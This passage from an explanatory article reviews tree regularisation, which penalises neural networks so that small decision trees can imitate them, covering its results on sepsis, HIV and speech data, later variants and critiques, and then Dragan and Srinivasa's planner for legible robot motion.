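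Wu and colleagues also checked whether repeated training gives the same explanation. With a strong penalty, seven of ten runs from different random starting weights produced exactly the same tree. Two others produced trees with the same splits plus extra branches that test noise inputs. The last tree begins with a test on a noise input and never tests the first input, even though the right answer can be yes only when that input is on. The paper describes all three of these trees as similar to the common one, with the same splits and some extra branches, but that description doesn't fit the last. Trees from weakly penalised networks varied far more, so a strong penalty makes the explanation more stable. A developer who trained the network once would still have had a one-in-ten chance of getting a misleading tree.

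### Results on patients and speech

The sepsis data come from intensive-care patients with a dangerous reaction to infection. Every hour, the network predicts five outcomes, such as death in hospital or the need for ventilation. In the HIV data, each step covers four to six months and the network predicts 15 outcomes. The speech task is to detect stop consonants, such as "b" and "g", which briefly block the flow of air. The table gives the 2018 paper's reported gains in AUC over L1 and L2 at similar path lengths.

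| Task | Source of data | Inputs per step | APL range | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 11,786 patients | 35 | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| HIV, low count of CD4 immune cells | 53,236 patients | 40 | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| HIV, trouble taking drugs as directed | 53,236 patients | 40 | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Stop consonants in speech | 630 speakers | 26 | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |

The gains are useful but limited to these ranges. When the penalty is very weak, all the networks behave like unpenalised ones, and when it is very strong, their predictions are no better than chance. Every method did badly at predicting which HIV patients have trouble with their drugs when path lengths were below the range in the table. The sepsis test set had only 294 patients, so a gain of 0.05 there could be partly due to chance. Wu and colleagues also tried the elastic net and found no visible difference from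 using L1 or L2 alone.

A more important baseline is a decision tree trained directly on the data. If it did as well, there would be no reason to train a network and then explain it. Wu and colleagues varied the minimum leaf size to get trees with a range of path lengths, and found that these trees usually couldn't match the tree-regularised networks at the same APL. The comparison favours the networks, though, because it pairs the network's AUC with the mimic tree's APL, and neither the network nor its mimic tree has both the accuracy and the short paths.

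A fairer test is to score the mimic tree itself. The 2021 paper does this on the task of predicting which sepsis patients need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Mimic trees were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data at low and especially at medium path lengths. Craven and Shavlik had found the same advantage with ordinary networks. A hospital could therefore use the mimic tree instead of the network, though it would lose some accuracy.

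Wu and colleagues also combined a GRU with a hidden Markov model, which assigns each step to one of a few states that people can inspect. The GRU corrects the Markov model's errors, and the tree penalty applies only to the GRU's part. An APL of zero would mean that the Markov model makes every prediction alone.

They report that the hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 on ventilation with a path length of 28, compared with 60 for a GRU with the same number of states. Their charts for ventilation stop at about 10 for the hybrid and 12.5 for the GRU, so the two figures are probably totals over all five outcomes. They add up path lengths this way in later experiments on the same patients. The shorter path also overstates how much easier the hybrid is to follow, because the tree explains only the corrections. Following a whole prediction also requires understanding the Markov model, which had 50 states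 in the ventilation experiment.

### When the tree and the network disagree

Fidelity measures how often the mimic tree and the network agree on test examples, even if both are wrong. In the 2018 paper, it ranged from 0.81 for deaths in hospital to 0.93 for deaths from HIV. The average was about 0.89, so the tree's prediction differs from the network's in roughly one case in nine.

Wu and colleagues consider a fidelity below 1 partly desirable, because a network that had learned exactly the tree's rule would have no advantage over the tree. They want the network to use more complicated reasoning on the difficult cases that a small tree can't handle.

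But if the tree and the network agree on 90% of patients, they are equally accurate on those patients, so any advantage of the network comes from the other 10%. The tree therefore fails to explain the predictions that justify using a network. A doctor can identify these predictions by running both models and looking for disagreements, as the 2021 paper suggests. This shows the doctor where the tree doesn't apply, but it doesn't provide another explanation.

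High fidelity can mean little when one answer is much more common than the other. In a printed tree for the maximum dose of vasopressors, the network gave the same answer for 98% of the hourly records, so a tree that always gave that answer would have had a fidelity of 0.98 on those records. The fidelity reported for this outcome is 0.93, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the reported one comes from a network of a different size and from other patients. Still, it would be more informative to report how much better the tree does than a constant answer.

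Fidelity also varies within a tree. One leaf of the tree for deaths in hospital holds 1,000 hourly records, and the network predicted one outcome for 514 of them and the other for 486, so the tree matches the network on only about half of these records. Other leaves hold tens of thousands of records for which the network always made the same prediction. Wu and colleagues print these counts in every leaf, which is a simple way to show readers where they can rely on the explanation.

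### Could doctors use the trees?

Wu and colleagues showed the sepsis trees to a clinical expert, who said the trees helped him understand what the models might be doing and decide whether to trust them. He thought the ventilation tree was sensible because most of its tests concern measures related to breathing, such as blood oxygen. Clinicians who worked on the HIV data confirmed that the initial amount of virus and the number of earlier treatments, both prominent in the tree, are useful for predicting which patients will have trouble taking their drugs. Patients with more virus tend to need more drugs, and a complicated regimen is harder to follow.

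The sepsis expert also noticed that the tree for deaths in hospital made odd predictions, with high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for others whose organs were failing. Wu and colleagues count this as a benefit of the method, because it led to hypotheses about how variables missing from the data had affected training.

A labelling mistake in the figures could also explain it. The tree predicts death for most patients under 64 with low blood urea, although low urea is usually a sign of healthy kidneys. The ventilation tree classifies every record with a low consciousness score as unventilated, but in the 2021 paper, a tree for the most severely ill patients appears to do the opposite. If the earlier figures have the "on" and "off" labels swapped, both trees make better medical sense. Either way, the expert found the oddity by reading a tree, and nobody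 could have found it by reading the network's weights. But if the labels are wrong, the episode shows how easily people can find reasons to accept a faulty explanation.

These comments are encouraging anecdotes from a handful of specialists. Neither the 2018 paper nor the 2021 paper reports a controlled test with users, such as asking doctors to predict the network's output with and without the tree. The claim that tree-regularised networks are easier to simulate is based on APL, and Wu and colleagues lowered their estimate of the APL a person can manage. In 2018 they described trees with path lengths up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand. By 2021 they thought an APL of up to 10 might be manageable, and one above 20 would be extremely hard or impossible to understand.

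The sepsis trees meet the later standard, but the HIV trees for drug-taking mostly do not. On the speech task, the penalty reduced the average path length only from 60 to 30 before accuracy suffered too much, and Wu and colleagues concede that 30 is still not interpretable.

Speech has a further problem, because its inputs are 26 numbers that summarise the sound spectrum. Most people can't interpret a test such as "is the seventh coefficient at most 0.3?", even when the path through the tree is short. Tree regularisation works best when each input means something to the reader, as age and blood pressure do.

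For images, Wu and colleagues had to construct such inputs by dividing each picture into grids of boxes, from two by two upwards, and giving the tree the average brightness of each box. The network still worked from the pixels. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, the tree penalty gave better accuracy than L1 or L2 at low and medium path lengths. L1 and L2 had almost no effect until they were strong enough to reduce the network to guessing. Unpenalised networks were over 10% more accurate than trees trained directly on the boxes.

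Each test in the tree then refers to a region of the picture that a person can look at. Many of the boxes fell on strokes or edges, and others on blank areas, which can help tell a 7 from a 9. These datasets contain small, centred objects on plain backgrounds, so the same box covers a similar part of the object in every picture. Wu and colleagues expect simple boxes would not be enough for ImageNet's photographs, where a dog might appear anywhere in the frame.

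## How far have later methods repaired tree regularisation?

Two years after proposing tree regularisation, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues reported that it was harder to use than their first results had suggested. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), they found that the accuracy of the path-length estimator was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs from different random starting weights often reached different solutions. They had these problems even with a single estimator and a single tree, so they called the method unreliable. Their 2021 paper instead attributes the problems to a newer version of the method and still describes the original method's trees as stable.

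The newer version, regional tree regularisation, was meant to solve a different problem. A single small tree may be unable to imitate a network for every patient, because doctors use different rules for different kinds of patient.

### One tree for each group

Regional tree regularisation divides the inputs into regions before training and fits a separate tree to the network's predictions in each region. Doctors suggested dividing the intensive care data by three levels of organ failure or five types of care unit, and the HIV data by four levels of immune cells. Wu and colleagues stress that the regions must be categories people already understand, or readers will not know which tree applies.

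The regions still share one network, so the penalty has to combine their average path lengths (APLs) into one number. The obvious choice, their sum, encourages training to give everyone in some groups the same answer. Suppose the network's rule takes five tests on average for a group of 900 patients and two for a group of 100. Replacing the smaller group's rule with a constant answer lowers the sum from 7 to 5, while the loss rises only through errors on those 100 patients. In experiments, penalising the sum did reduce easy regions to a single answer while harder ones stayed complex.

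Penalising only the largest APL removes this incentive, because the penalty in the example stays at 5 whatever happens to the smaller group. But training then tends to oscillate. While the penalty simplifies the worst region, the others can become more complex and gain accuracy, until one of them becomes the worst. On standard datasets, training took about 900 epochs to settle, nine times as many as with other penalties.

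The solution was a function called sparsemax, which turns the APLs into weights that say how much of the penalty falls on each region. It subtracts a threshold τ from every APL and replaces negative results with zero:

p_r = max(APL_r − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that the weights p_r add up to 1

For three regions with APLs of 5, 4.6 and 2, sparsemax has a τ of 4.3 and gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03. Softmax never gives a region zero weight, and when Wu and colleagues tried it, it oversimplified easy regions just as the sum had. Sparsemax gives those regions zero weight but can penalise several hard ones at once, which prevents the oscillation. It reached nearly the same solutions as penalising the largest APL, in about a tenth of the epochs.

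### Making the estimators more accurate

Each region needs its own estimator, and a small change to the network can greatly alter the APL of a small region. Wu and colleagues modified the method in three ways to keep the estimates accurate.

They gave the estimators more examples by blending sets of the network's recent weights (for instance, 50% of one set, 30% of another and 20% of a third) and computing the true APL of each blend. This reduced the estimates' mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015.

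Wu and colleagues also fixed the random seed of the tree-fitting software. To save time, this software considers only a random selection of inputs at each split, so the same network could produce trees with different APLs, giving the estimator contradictory training examples. Fixing the seed reduced the estimator's error from 0.116 to 0.024. This removes the variation from the training examples, but another seed might still give the reader a different tree. As an alternative, Wu and colleagues suggest averaging the APL over several fixed seeds.

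Finally, they pruned each tree on held-out examples, because redundant branches lengthen its paths without changing any prediction.

These changes mattered a great deal on a toy problem with 25 regions. Without the blended examples, the estimates were so poor that the penalty had little effect on the network. The 2021 paper adds that the learning rate must be small, or the APL swings between high and low values and the estimator memorises the latest one.

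### What the regional version achieved

In another toy problem, the correct boundary followed five rectangles placed side by side, three of them slightly lower than the other two. Wu and colleagues trained the networks on 250 points, some with wrong labels, and tested them on 5,000.

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average APL over the five regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
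| One tree for all regions | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Regional, sum of APLs | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Regional, largest APL only | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| Regional, sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

Sparsemax raised accuracy from 84.5% to 93.1% but added about two tests per prediction. But the regional penalties used the borders between the rectangles, which are a large part of the answer, and according to the 2021 paper, a single tree might capture the pattern with very careful tuning.

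The evidence from four standard datasets is a little stronger. Regional networks were the most accurate on all four, and beat networks with a single-tree penalty when paths were short (an APL of 3 to 6 for bank marketing, for example). Giving the single-tree method the region as an extra input did not help, so the advantage did not come only from knowing the regions. However, a clustering algorithm chose these regions, so they may not be categories a reader would recognise.

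On the intensive-care data, the single-tree penalty often barely simplified the network, or produced one that was complex and inaccurate. The 2018 paper reported much better results for similar patients, although the networks and some of the outcomes were different.

Splitting the patients into groups did not make the trees match the network noticeably better. Fidelity averaged 89% over six datasets, about the same as in 2018, though a stronger penalty can raise it but lower accuracy. Splitting also produced more trees to read. The HIV network needs 60, one for each combination of 15 outcomes and four levels of immune cells. A doctor can check a single prediction with one tree, but an auditor would have to read all of them.

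The regional method is also slower. On the intensive-care data, an epoch took 2.4 seconds with an L2 penalty, about 27 seconds with a single-tree penalty and 46 with a five-region penalty. The two tree-penalty times include retraining the estimators, and retraining less often shortens them.

### Replacing the estimator with a formula

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher wanted a penalty that would make networks easy for trees to imitate without a second network. The penalty that Schaaf and colleagues proposed is a formula computed directly from the weights:

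Ω = λ₁ · Σ_l ‖W_l‖₁ + λ_orth · Σ_l ‖W_lᵀW_l − I‖₁

W_l is the matrix of weights in layer l, and each column holds one unit's incoming weights. ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The first term is an ordinary L1 penalty, which encourages each unit to depend on few inputs, ideally one, so that its boundary runs parallel to an axis.

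With L1 alone, many units might end up using the same input. The second term discourages this by pushing the units' weights towards being orthogonal, or at right angles to one another. Suppose a layer has two units and two inputs:

| Weights of the two units | L1 term | Orthogonal term |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) | 2.8 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

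In the first row, both units use the same input. In the second, the units are orthogonal, but their lines are diagonal, which makes them hard for a tree to copy. The pair in the third row has the lowest total, and its lines are the easiest for a tree to copy.

Schaaf and colleagues tested this penalty on eight datasets and tried to compare it with the 2018 version of tree regularisation, but they got tree regularisation to work on only three. On the other five, increasing its strength did not reliably shorten the trees, which they think may be because the two networks have so many parameters to train. One of the five was an income dataset for which Wu and colleagues had reported results, so experience with the method may matter. Even so, a method that other researchers can't get to work on most of the datasets they try is hard to recommend, and this supports the less flattering of Wu and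 colleagues' two accounts.

Where tree regularisation did work, training took 30 to 70 times as long as with the new penalty. On the breast cancer data, it took 471 seconds with tree regularisation and 6.4 seconds with the new penalty.

Tree regularisation was still the only method to combine high accuracy with short paths on the parabola problem from the 2018 paper. The L1-orthogonal penalty gave short paths but relatively poor accuracy. Schaaf and colleagues point out that the problem has only two inputs, and that the penalty works best when the correct boundaries are roughly parallel to the axes. The size of the network is another likely reason, because the first layer had 100 units and at most two directions can be at right angles to each other in two dimensions.

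On the seven real datasets, the new penalty generally gave the best combination of accuracy and short paths. On the largest, where the task is to predict whether diabetes patients return to hospital, it raised the tree's fidelity from 81% to 92%. On the task of identifying poisonous mushrooms, fidelity was 98% with or without a penalty.

### Different runs, different explanations

An explanation can have high fidelity and still change when the network is retrained. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks with the same settings but different starting weights, and fitted a tree to each. They measured consistency, the share of test cases on which all ten trees made the same prediction. At one setting on the diabetes data, consistency was 0.59, although the trees matched their own networks 98% of the time on average. A variant that measures orthogonality differently had a consistency of 0.52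 at one setting on the mushroom data.

This measure is strict, because a case counts as a disagreement if even one of the ten trees differs from the rest. But the trees' mistakes in copying their networks can't explain all of the disagreement. If each tree differs from its network on 2% of cases, those mistakes can affect at most 20% of cases across the ten trees, and the trees disagreed on 41%. So the networks themselves must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the patients. A tree can describe one of these networks accurately and still reveal little about how diabetes patients differ, since another training run could have produced a different rule.

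Schaaf and colleagues found that stronger penalties tended to make the trees less consistent, though not in the diabetes results. Wu and colleagues found that strong penalties made trees more stable. The findings may not conflict, because the two groups used different penalties and compared different things. Wu and colleagues compared the shapes of the trees, and trees with different shapes can make the same predictions.

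The mushroom data also show that a tree can be too short. One tree with an APL of 1 tested only whether a mushroom had no odour. Anyone can simulate this tree, but Schaaf and colleagues thought it gave too little information to draw conclusions about the network. They preferred a tree with an APL of 6.1, which showed how several features combined to give a prediction. If the first network did rely on odour alone, its tree explained it completely, and the problem was the network itself, whose AUC of 0.88 is too low for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

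### Penalising explanations that fit badly

The APL measures how long a tree's decision paths are, and only indirectly how well the tree matches the network. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) directly penalises the mismatch between a network and its local explanations, which describe how the network behaves near one input. The popular tool LIME produces such explanations by fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs around that input.

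For each training example, their method, ExpO, samples nearby points, runs the network on them and fits a linear model to the results. The penalty is the average squared difference between the two:

Ω(x) = (1/m) · Σ_j (f(x_j) − g_x(x_j))²

Here f is the network, g_x is the linear model fitted around x, and x_1 to x_m are the sampled points. Suppose the network computes x² and the points are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The best straight line misses the three outputs by 0.08, 0.17 and 0.08, so the penalty is about 0.014. A network that computes 10x has a penalty of zero, because a straight line fits it exactly, however steep it is.

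This penalty changes smoothly with the network's weights, so it needs no estimator. It needs at least as many sampled points as there are inputs, since otherwise a linear model can fit them perfectly and the penalty is always zero. The computation needed for fitting also grows with the cube of the number of inputs. A faster version varies one randomly chosen input at a time, which halved the time per step on a large dataset of songs.

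Plumb and colleagues tested the method on seven regression datasets and on predicting deaths in hospital. The error of LIME's explanations on new data fell from 0.140 to 0.057 for house prices and from 0.033 to 0.0025 for wine quality. They put the smallest improvements at around 25%, though a few in their table are closer to 20%. The networks' predictions were usually about as accurate as before, and sometimes more accurate.

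They also tested whether people could use the explanations. Participants changed features of a house one at a time to raise the network's predicted price, with an explanation to guide each step. They needed 8.00 steps on average with the penalised network and 11.45 with an ordinary one. This is better evidence than a lower penalty alone, but people could steer a prediction without understanding the network as a whole.

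A local explanation also has a narrow scope. Wu and colleagues point out that a doctor who reads an explanation for one patient can't tell whether it holds for another, whereas a regional tree covers a whole group of patients.

Tree regularisation and the penalty of Plumb and colleagues can work against each other. A decision tree's output jumps at each threshold, and a straight line fits a jump badly. Plumb and colleagues found that small decision trees are hard to explain with LIME, so a network that scores well on tree regularisation may score badly on their penalty. Whether a network counts as easy to explain therefore depends on the kind of explanation the designer chooses.

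In *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023) extended the approach to images. Their penalty applies to explanations that rank pixels by importance. If a ranking is right, adding the top pixels to a blank image should quickly raise the network's confidence, and deleting them from the original should quickly lower it. Adding or deleting a pixel is all-or-nothing, so they replaced it with a gradual fade that works with gradient descent. Fine-tuning with this penalty improved the insertion and deletion scores on all their datasets while keeping accuracy high.

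A designer can also use a more flexible explanation without retraining the network. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces LIME's linear model with a tree-shaped neural network, which follows curved boundaries more closely. This improves fidelity but makes the explanation more complicated.

### Tree regularisation for power grids

*An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the path-length penalty and its estimator but changes the tree. Its network predicts whether a power grid will stay stable after a fault. The tree imitates the network's predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, so it can distinguish a 53% chance of stability from a 97% chance. It can test quantities that engineers use, such as the sine of a generator's power angle, as well as the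 raw measurements.

The method was compared with an earlier form of tree regularisation on 2,000 simulated cases from a regional grid in China, with 500 held out for testing.

| Method and penalty strength | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, 0.001 | 97.1% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| New method, 1 | 94.3% | 92.6% | 97.1% |
| New method, 100 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 99.1% |
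| Earlier tree regularisation, 1 | 93.1% | 89.0% | 93.9% |

At a strength of 1, the penalty lowered the network's accuracy by about three percentage points and raised fidelity by twelve. The comparison with the earlier method suggests that the new quantities made the tree better at imitating the network, which helps at least those readers who know what the quantities mean. At a strength of 100, the tree imitated the network almost perfectly, but the network was usually wrong, so fidelity is useless on its own.

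The estimator remained a weak point. The network had 126,452 weights, and the estimator had more than 126 million. Wang and colleagues made extra training examples by adding random noise to the network's weights, and gave less importance to examples from early in training. The noise reduced the average error in the estimated path length from 1.12 tests to 0.72. At the weak penalty they used for this comparison, the two changes together raised fidelity only from 83.1% to 84.7%.

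### Why not use the tree itself?

Matthew Barnett makes a general case for such penalties in the post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*. A designer could take any algorithm that people understand, such as a decision tree, and penalise the network if the algorithm can't approximate it well. Barnett concedes that the resulting networks are not strictly simulatable, because the tree only approximates them.

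In the discussion of the post, a reader asked why anyone should use the network if the tree is interpretable. The reader also argued that difficult tasks such as image classification will always require a large tree, which is no easier to understand than a network. Barnett replied that the hope is to combine a network's performance with an explanation people can follow, and agreed that tree regularisation does not achieve this.

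The objection is that the network is unnecessary if a small tree predicts well enough, and that otherwise the tree leaves out whatever makes the network better.

Rudin (2018) applies similar reasoning to medicine and criminal justice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, and adds that an explanation can mislead even when its predictions match the model's. A model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history without using race. Because race is correlated with both, an explanation could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, and a judge would then think the model was using race. Mimic trees carry the same risk because they learn only from the network's outputs.

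Rudin doubts that networks are generally more accurate than trees for data with meaningful inputs, although accuracy is the usual argument for using networks. A rule list that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, a commercial model that uses more than 130 pieces of information. In her work on New York's electrical grid, interpreting the results and then correcting the data improved predictions more than the choice of algorithm did.

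The experiments on tree regularisation give the reply some support. Wu and colleagues found that regional networks were more accurate than sets of ordinary trees, one per region, at the same APL. But under very strong penalties the two performed about equally, so the network lost its advantage as it became more like a tree. Schaaf and colleagues found only small differences between their networks and ordinary trees on the iris and breast cancer data, and larger ones on the mushroom and Titanic data.

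Like the 2018 comparisons, these comparisons favour the networks because they pair the network's accuracy with the mimic tree's path length. The ordinary trees also come from standard software that chooses one split at a time. Rudin asks whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. Newer algorithms can search for the best small tree or rule list as a whole, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Schaaf and colleagues included one.

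A better defence of tree regularisation is that it can produce better trees. In the power-grid experiment, a stronger penalty raised the tree's accuracy from 83.2% to 92.6%, within two points of the network. An HIV specialist preferred a tree taken from a regional network to one trained directly on the same group of patients, because the first tree made more use of the virus's genetics. Anyone who defends the method this way largely accepts the objection, since they are treating the network as a means of finding a tree that people can use in its place.

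*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) concludes that tree regularisation penalties reduce accuracy somewhat and add little interpretability, because people still have to rely on an approximation fitted afterwards.

Some researchers avoid the approximation by training a tree with gradient descent and penalising the tree itself. Its explanation then has perfect fidelity, because the tree makes the predictions. The soft tree that Frosst and Hinton trained on handwritten digits was of this kind, but every test in it combined 784 pixels. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) addresses this problem with a penalty that encourages each test to depend mainly on a few inputs. It scales the weights in a test so that they add up to 1, and defines the effective number of inputs as

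N_eff = 1 / Σ_j ρ_j²

where ρ_j is the scaled weight of input j. Two inputs with equal weights give N_eff = 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.2. The penalty is soft, so the small weights need not reach zero.

Soft trees can also be hard to read because each prediction blends the outputs of many leaves. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) adds a penalty that concentrates each prediction on fewer leaves. In one tree trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the penalty raised a score for how far five leaves dominate the prediction from 0.10 to 0.85. But with the penalty, that tree's best accuracy was 61%, and the best of any tree tested was 66%, far below what ordinary image networks achieve.

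## How can a robot's motion be optimised to show its goal?

A motion planner, the software that chooses the path of a robot's arm, can optimise a measure of how easily a person watching could read the robot's goal from its movement. This can help someone clearing a table beside the robot tell what it is about to pick up.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Handwriting shows a similar difference. People make some effort to write legibly for others, but a friend who opened their diary would expect their usual scrawl.

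A direct reach for the only cup on a table is both legible and predictable. If two cups stand close together, a direct reach for either looks much the same, so the predictable motion is ambiguous. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) showed how a planner can find legible paths in such cases. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) combined the two earlier papers.

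### From movement to goal

Both measures depend on a cost C, which stands for whatever the observer expects the robot to minimise. If people expect its hand to take the shortest route, C is the length of the path. The predictability of a path ξ is

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

The lowest-cost path is the most predictable, and each extra unit of cost cuts the score by 63%. The same formula describes how probable a path seems to the observer, who finds longer paths more surprising. In the doctoral thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan justifies the exponential as the least biased choice for an observer who expects a certain average cost.

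For legibility, the planner needs the probability that an observer would give each goal G after seeing only the first part of the path, from the start S to the current position Q. Bayes' rule gives

P(G | ξ_S→Q) ∝ P(ξ_S→Q | G) · P(G)

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. The other factor is the probability of seeing this movement if the robot were heading for G. It equals the share of probability, among all paths from S to G, that belongs to paths beginning with the observed part:

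P(ξ_S→Q | G) = exp(−C[ξ_S→Q]) · ∫ exp(−C[ξ_Q→G]) / ∫ exp(−C[ξ_S→G])

The integral on top covers every way of continuing from Q to G, and the one below covers every way of going from S to G. An arm with many joints has too many paths to add up, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each integral using only its cheapest path. (For a quadratic cost, this changes only a constant factor, which cancels out.) If V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, the result is

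P(G | ξ_S→Q) ∝ exp(−C[ξ_S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) · P(G)

The fraction compares the cost of reaching G through the observed movement with the cost of going there directly. A goal looks unlikely if the observed movement would be an inefficient way to reach it.

### An example with two goals

Suppose a hand starts at (0, 0) and could be reaching for a cup at (1, 4) or one at (−1, 4). Its true goal is the cup at (1, 4). The cost is the length of the path, and the two cups seem equally likely at first. Both cups are 4.12 from the start, so V_G(S) is the same for each. The cost of the movement so far is also the same for each. These terms cancel, leaving only the remaining distances.

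Halfway along the straight path, at (0.5, 2), the hand is 2.06 from the true goal and 2.5 from the other cup. The probability of the true goal is

exp(−2.06) / (exp(−2.06) + exp(−2.5)) = 0.61

If the hand swings out to (1.5, 2) instead, it is still 2.06 from the true goal but 3.20 from the other cup, and the probability rises to 0.76. The detour lengthens the whole path by 0.44, from 4.12 to 4.56, which lowers its predictability by about a third.

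The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ_S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early in the motion, because an observer gains little from learning the goal when the hand has nearly arrived. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the motion's duration. As a rough example, suppose we check the probability only at the start, the halfway point and the end, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. The probability at the start is 0.5 on either path, so the straight path would score (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.61) / 1.5 = 0.54, and the detour would score 0.59.

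These numbers depend on the unit of length. If the unit were a tenth as long, every cost would be ten times larger and the 0.61 would become 0.99, so the planner would gain little by exaggerating the motion. The scale of C is therefore an assumption about how sharply people distinguish efficient from inefficient movement. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) makes this assumption explicit by dividing the cost by a number that represents inattention. As that number grows, the modelled observer's beliefs get closer to 50–50.

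### How exaggeration emerges

The planner starts with the most predictable path and improves it in small steps. At each step, it calculates how moving each point on the path would change the legibility score. The score rises when the path passes through positions from which the true goal is easy to reach and the other goals are hard to reach, so the hand swings away from the wrong cup. Animators have long used exaggeration to make a character's intentions clear. Dragan and Srinivasa did not program exaggeration into the planner, but it follows from the formula for the score.

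The same formula can produce other signals. In the thesis, a robot opens its fingers wider than necessary to show that it will take the larger of two objects. A sideways swing that is clear to someone facing the robot may be hard to see for someone beside it. If the planner computes the cost from the second person's viewpoint, the robot exaggerates in a direction that person can see. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) compared ten legibility methods in *A new approach to evaluating legibility* and also found that the viewing angle affects how people judge a motion.

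Exaggerating the motion doesn't always help. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because leaning to either side suggests that the robot is reaching for a neighbouring object. If there is an obstacle on the side away from the wrong object, the legible path passes closer to the obstacle than people would expect.

### The trust region

The legibility score does not limit how much the planner exaggerates. In the two-cup example, the probability of the true goal is 0.84 if the hand goes through (3, 2) and 0.88 if it goes through (10, 2), although the second path is nearly five times as long as the straight one. A hand that went even further would score slightly higher at that point.

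Dragan and Srinivasa prove that this can happen to the whole path. Their cost is the squared speed added up over time, for which the best path is also a straight line. With two goals, the gradient at every point on the path is directed from the wrong goal towards the true one and is never zero at a finite distance, so bulging further always raises the score. C therefore grows without limit, and the predictability exp(−C) falls towards zero.

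The fault is in the observer model, which includes only the listed goals. It compares how badly the movement fits each one, but has no way to register that the movement fits none of them. A real person who saw the robot's hand set off across the room would probably think the robot had malfunctioned or had another goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is to trust the observer model only for paths that are reasonably predictable. They call this set of paths a trust region:

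maximise over ξ: Legibility(ξ), with C[ξ] ≤ β

In the two-cup example, β = 4.6 would allow the detour through (1.5, 2) and rule out the one through (3, 2), which has a length of 6.43.

While the path is inside the trust region, the planner simply increases legibility. When the path reaches the edge, each step instead follows the gradient of

Legibility(ξ) − λ · C[ξ]

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much more legible the motion could be if β were slightly higher. The hard constraint therefore acts like a soft penalty on unpredictability, but the designer sets β, and the planner recalculates λ at each step to keep the cost at the limit. Because λ multiplies the cost of the movement rather than the interpretability term, a larger λ makes the motion less legible, the opposite of its effect in tree regularisation. Goyal and colleagues use an ordinary soft penalty, which adds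 a legibility term with a fixed coefficient to the costs of safety and efficiency.

### Do the scores match what people see?

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether the two scores reflected human judgements. The participants watched slowed-down videos of a character reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human actor whose head was out of the frame so that viewers couldn't infer the goal from their gaze. For each character, the researchers made one path that scored higher on predictability and another that scored higher on legibility.

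To measure predictability, the researchers told some participants the goal and asked them to draw the path they expected. These participants then watched both videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched their expectation. Other participants, who weren't told the goal, watched one video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored 0, and a correct guess scored higher the earlier it came.

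Overall, each path did better on its own measure. The predictable paths matched people's expectations better by an average of 0.8 points. The legible paths scored 6.75 for early, correct guesses, compared with 5.73 for the predictable paths and 2.5 for random guessing. But both effects were small, with the choice of path explaining only about 2% of the variation in either measure. For HERB, the legibility formula had predicted little difference (0.67 against 0.63).

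The actor's legible path gave less of an advantage than the dot's or HERB's. People who watched it usually guessed correctly but took longer to commit to an answer, perhaps because even slightly odd movements make us less confident about what another person is doing. The article reports the actor's predictability result as a success but gives a p-value of 0.28, which would mean that chance could easily explain the difference. This is probably a misprint for 0.028.

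HERB's "predictable" path was no more expected than its legible one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, each gave a different answer and a different reason. One person thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time. A C that favours straight lines did not match what many of these observers expected, and no single C would have matched all of their expectations.

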